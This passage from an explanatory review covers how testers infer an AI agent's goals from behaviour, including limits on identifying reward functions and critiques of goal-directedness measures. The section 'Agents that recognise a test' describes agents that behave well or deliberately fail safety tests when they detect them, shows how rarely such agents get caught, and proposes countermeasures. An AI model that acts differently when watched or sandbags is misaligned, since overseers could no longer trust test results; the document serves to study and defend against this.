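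A tester who knows how the environment works can try to infer the agent's reward function from its policy, but many reward functions usually fit. Suppose a planner walks from A2 to D2. A reward of 1 in D2 explains the route, but so does a reward of 100 there, or 1 in every cell of column D. A reward of 0 everywhere fits both the planner and the random agent, because it makes all routes equally good.

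New starting cells can rule out some of these. An agent that wants to reach any cell in column D will stop at D1 if it gets there first, while an agent that wants D2 will carry on. Other differences never affect the agent's choices. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward of 0.45 for entering C2 and a penalty of 0.5 for leaving it. Starting from A2, it enters C2 on its second step and leaves on its third. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 and loses 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. The reward and penalty also cancel on every later visit, so the best policy stays the same. No behavioural test can detect such differences, but a tester who ignores them will still predict the agent correctly.

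Richens and colleagues note that even a tester who knows the optimal policy can identify the reward function only if they know that policy for several environments. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything and acts optimally in every new environment, and if the experimenter can design those environments freely. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

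*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that almost any system with inputs and outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can count as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill. On this view, whether such a goal is meaningful depends on a reference point that the observer chooses arbitrarily. That choice affects the result, but the result can still contradict what the observer expected. An observer who fixes a list of goals and simple rules before the test, as in Orseau and colleagues' method, may find that a rule predicts the system better than any goal does. The rule "its output never changes" already predicts everything the broken thermostat will do, so adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

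### Predicting what an agent will do after an untested change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an agent's past behaviour determines its choices in a new environment. They generously assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world, chooses the best action according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment.

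In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models agree about everything in the original data but disagree about these patients:

| Patients | Success with A | Success with B | Better choice |
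|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the other drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the other drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who has seen only the original patients cannot tell which model the AI has, no matter how many of its decisions they have recorded. With the data, B's advantage over A in the new patients, by the AI's own estimate, must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points, instead of anywhere from −100 to +100. The narrower range still includes 0, so the data rule out neither choice.

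Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour gives no information about the AI's preference if the observer knows that something will change but not how. Data from several environments narrow the range of possible preferences. This is a strong argument for saving varied disturbances for the test, because each one adds an environment. The proof limits what a tester can predict about changes they have not tried. It does not apply to choices the tester has already seen, such as what the AI prescribes to patients on the other drug.

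Behavioural tests cannot settle some questions about aims. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, by its own model, each person's expected outcome would be the same had they belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour observed in an environment is compatible with this intention, so an observer can never conclude from that behaviour that the AI intends to be unfair.

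A tester can recover a model from a general agent but cannot predict a medical AI that acts on one, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. The model that Richens and colleagues recover describes what the agent's own actions lead to in an unchanged environment. The other drug changes a cause that the medical AI does not control. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

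### Whether a goal is there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system is goal-directed. They mainly criticise a 2024 definition that counts behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming the system is optimising for that goal.

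Several of their cases involve a mouse looking for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random acts just like one that wants cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, moving at random again looks the same as pursuing the cheese. A tester can avoid these cases by using only tasks in which different actions lead to different outcomes, and by checking that a random agent fails.

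Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. Replacing the piece with another would distinguish wanting that piece from wanting any cheese, but every answer allows a finer question. In practice, a tester can only say which of the listed goals fits best. If an agent follows a red cross when the cross moves, the tester can report that behaviour but can't conclude that the agent wants the red cross specifically, because any red object might do.

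Behaviour is also harder to interpret when agents compete. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Most of the tests avoid this problem by using a single agent, so their results may not carry over to agents that compete.

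Rajcic and Søgaard accept the reply that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. That is enough for most of the tests. Two observers can check whether an agent changes its route after the reward moves, even if they disagree about whether to call the reward its goal.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these inferences assume that the agent behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. Neither result would then show how it behaves outside the test.

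An agent can behave differently in a test only if it can detect some sign of the test. A Q-learner that observes only its own cell cannot tell a test from an ordinary round if the cells look the same. An agent with memory, or one that reads its instructions, has far more information for telling them apart. An agent need not be deceptive to behave differently in tests. Déletang and colleagues' maze agent chose its direction by the type of floor, an incidental feature, and a feature found only in tests could control behaviour in the same way.

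An agent may be hard to catch even if it occasionally fails to recognise a test. Suppose an agent abandons its assigned goal in 20% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will abandon the goal in only 1% of them, and the probability that it passes 100 tests in a row is 37%. If it recognised none, that probability would be about two in ten billion.

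An agent cannot have practised a response to a disturbance it never met in training, but it may recognise the test because the disturbance is strange. The tester can reduce this risk by introducing disturbances at random moments in ordinary use and keeping them as mild and as rare as natural ones. The tester can also run the same disturbance in a setting that looks like a test and in one that does not. If the agent responds differently in the two settings, its laboratory results do not carry over to ordinary use. A matching response is less informative, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

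Internal probes offer evidence that does not depend on what the agent chooses to do. A tester could train a probe to use the network's activity to distinguish test runs from ordinary ones. But the probe might succeed merely because the grids look different, so the runs have to match in everything except the cue that marks a test. A probe could also miss a longer plan if it is applied only after the agent has reasoned about its move. In the language model that Arghal and colleagues probed, activity before this reasoning contained more information about the layout and later steps, while activity afterwards was mainly about the next action.

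Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This result is evidence against using one probe for many separately trained systems. It is weaker evidence against probing the activity of a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did.

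### Reading mixed results

Most agents will pass some tests and fail others. The most useful information is which tests an agent passes and which it fails, and an average score would hide this. The tester's own comparison agents show how much each combination counts as evidence of an intention.

Suppose planners pass the revaluation test in 90% of runs and Q-learners in 10%, while planners pass the distraction test in 80% of runs and Q-learners in 40%. An agent passes revaluation but fails the distraction test. If the two results are independent within each kind of agent, this happens with 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of planners and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of Q-learners. The mixed result still favours the planner by three to one. The tester can check the assumption of independence by counting how often the comparison agents produce this combination. The agent may also be of neither kind, which is why the combination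 should lead to another test:

| Result | Possible explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Passes revaluation, fails goal perseverance | It compares its options afresh at every step | Make replanning costly and repeat the push |
| Passes goal perseverance, fails revaluation | It follows a habit, or keeps a goal whatever the goal is worth | Seal off the goal and see whether it stops |
| Resists distractors, fails revaluation | It does not notice changes, or needs retraining to respond | Offer a gold coin that is worth fetching |
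| Passes every test, behaves differently in use | It recognises tests, or use involves an untested change | Recreate the failure within ordinary use |

An agent can fail any of the tests because it is unable to do the task. Arghal and colleagues found that language-model agents, including leading ones, often retraced their steps needlessly when they could see only part of a grid. In a perseverance test, this might look like wavering between goals.

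An agent that passes revaluation but fails the distraction test may still be acting for an outcome. Suppose it is in B2 and keeps fetching a coin worth 0.1 from B1, although the detour is worthwhile only if the coin is worth more than 0.17. It may have overestimated the coin's value. To check, the tester can double the reward in D2, which raises the threshold for a worthwhile detour to 0.34. An agent that weighs the two rewards will then make the detour only for a more valuable coin than before.

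The tester can also apply the revaluation test to the distractor. The agent learns in separate rounds, without the other goal, that the coin is now worth nothing, and the tester then returns the agent to B2. If the agent walks past the coin at once, it had been fetching the coin for its value. If it still turns south, the coin itself triggers the step, and the agent's earlier pass does not extend to situations with a coin in view.
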